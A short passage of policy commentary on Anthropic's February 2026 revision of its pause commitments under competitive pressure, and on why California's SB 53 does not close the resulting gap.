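Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. According to GovAI, the original version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

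Anthropic still promises to delay models that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

This is a reasonable response to competition, but it makes the promise weakest when several companies are closely matched and some are careless. Only a rule that applied to every developer could fix that. SB 53 doesn't fix it, because it lets each company choose its own safeguards and doesn't require anyone to withhold a dangerous model.
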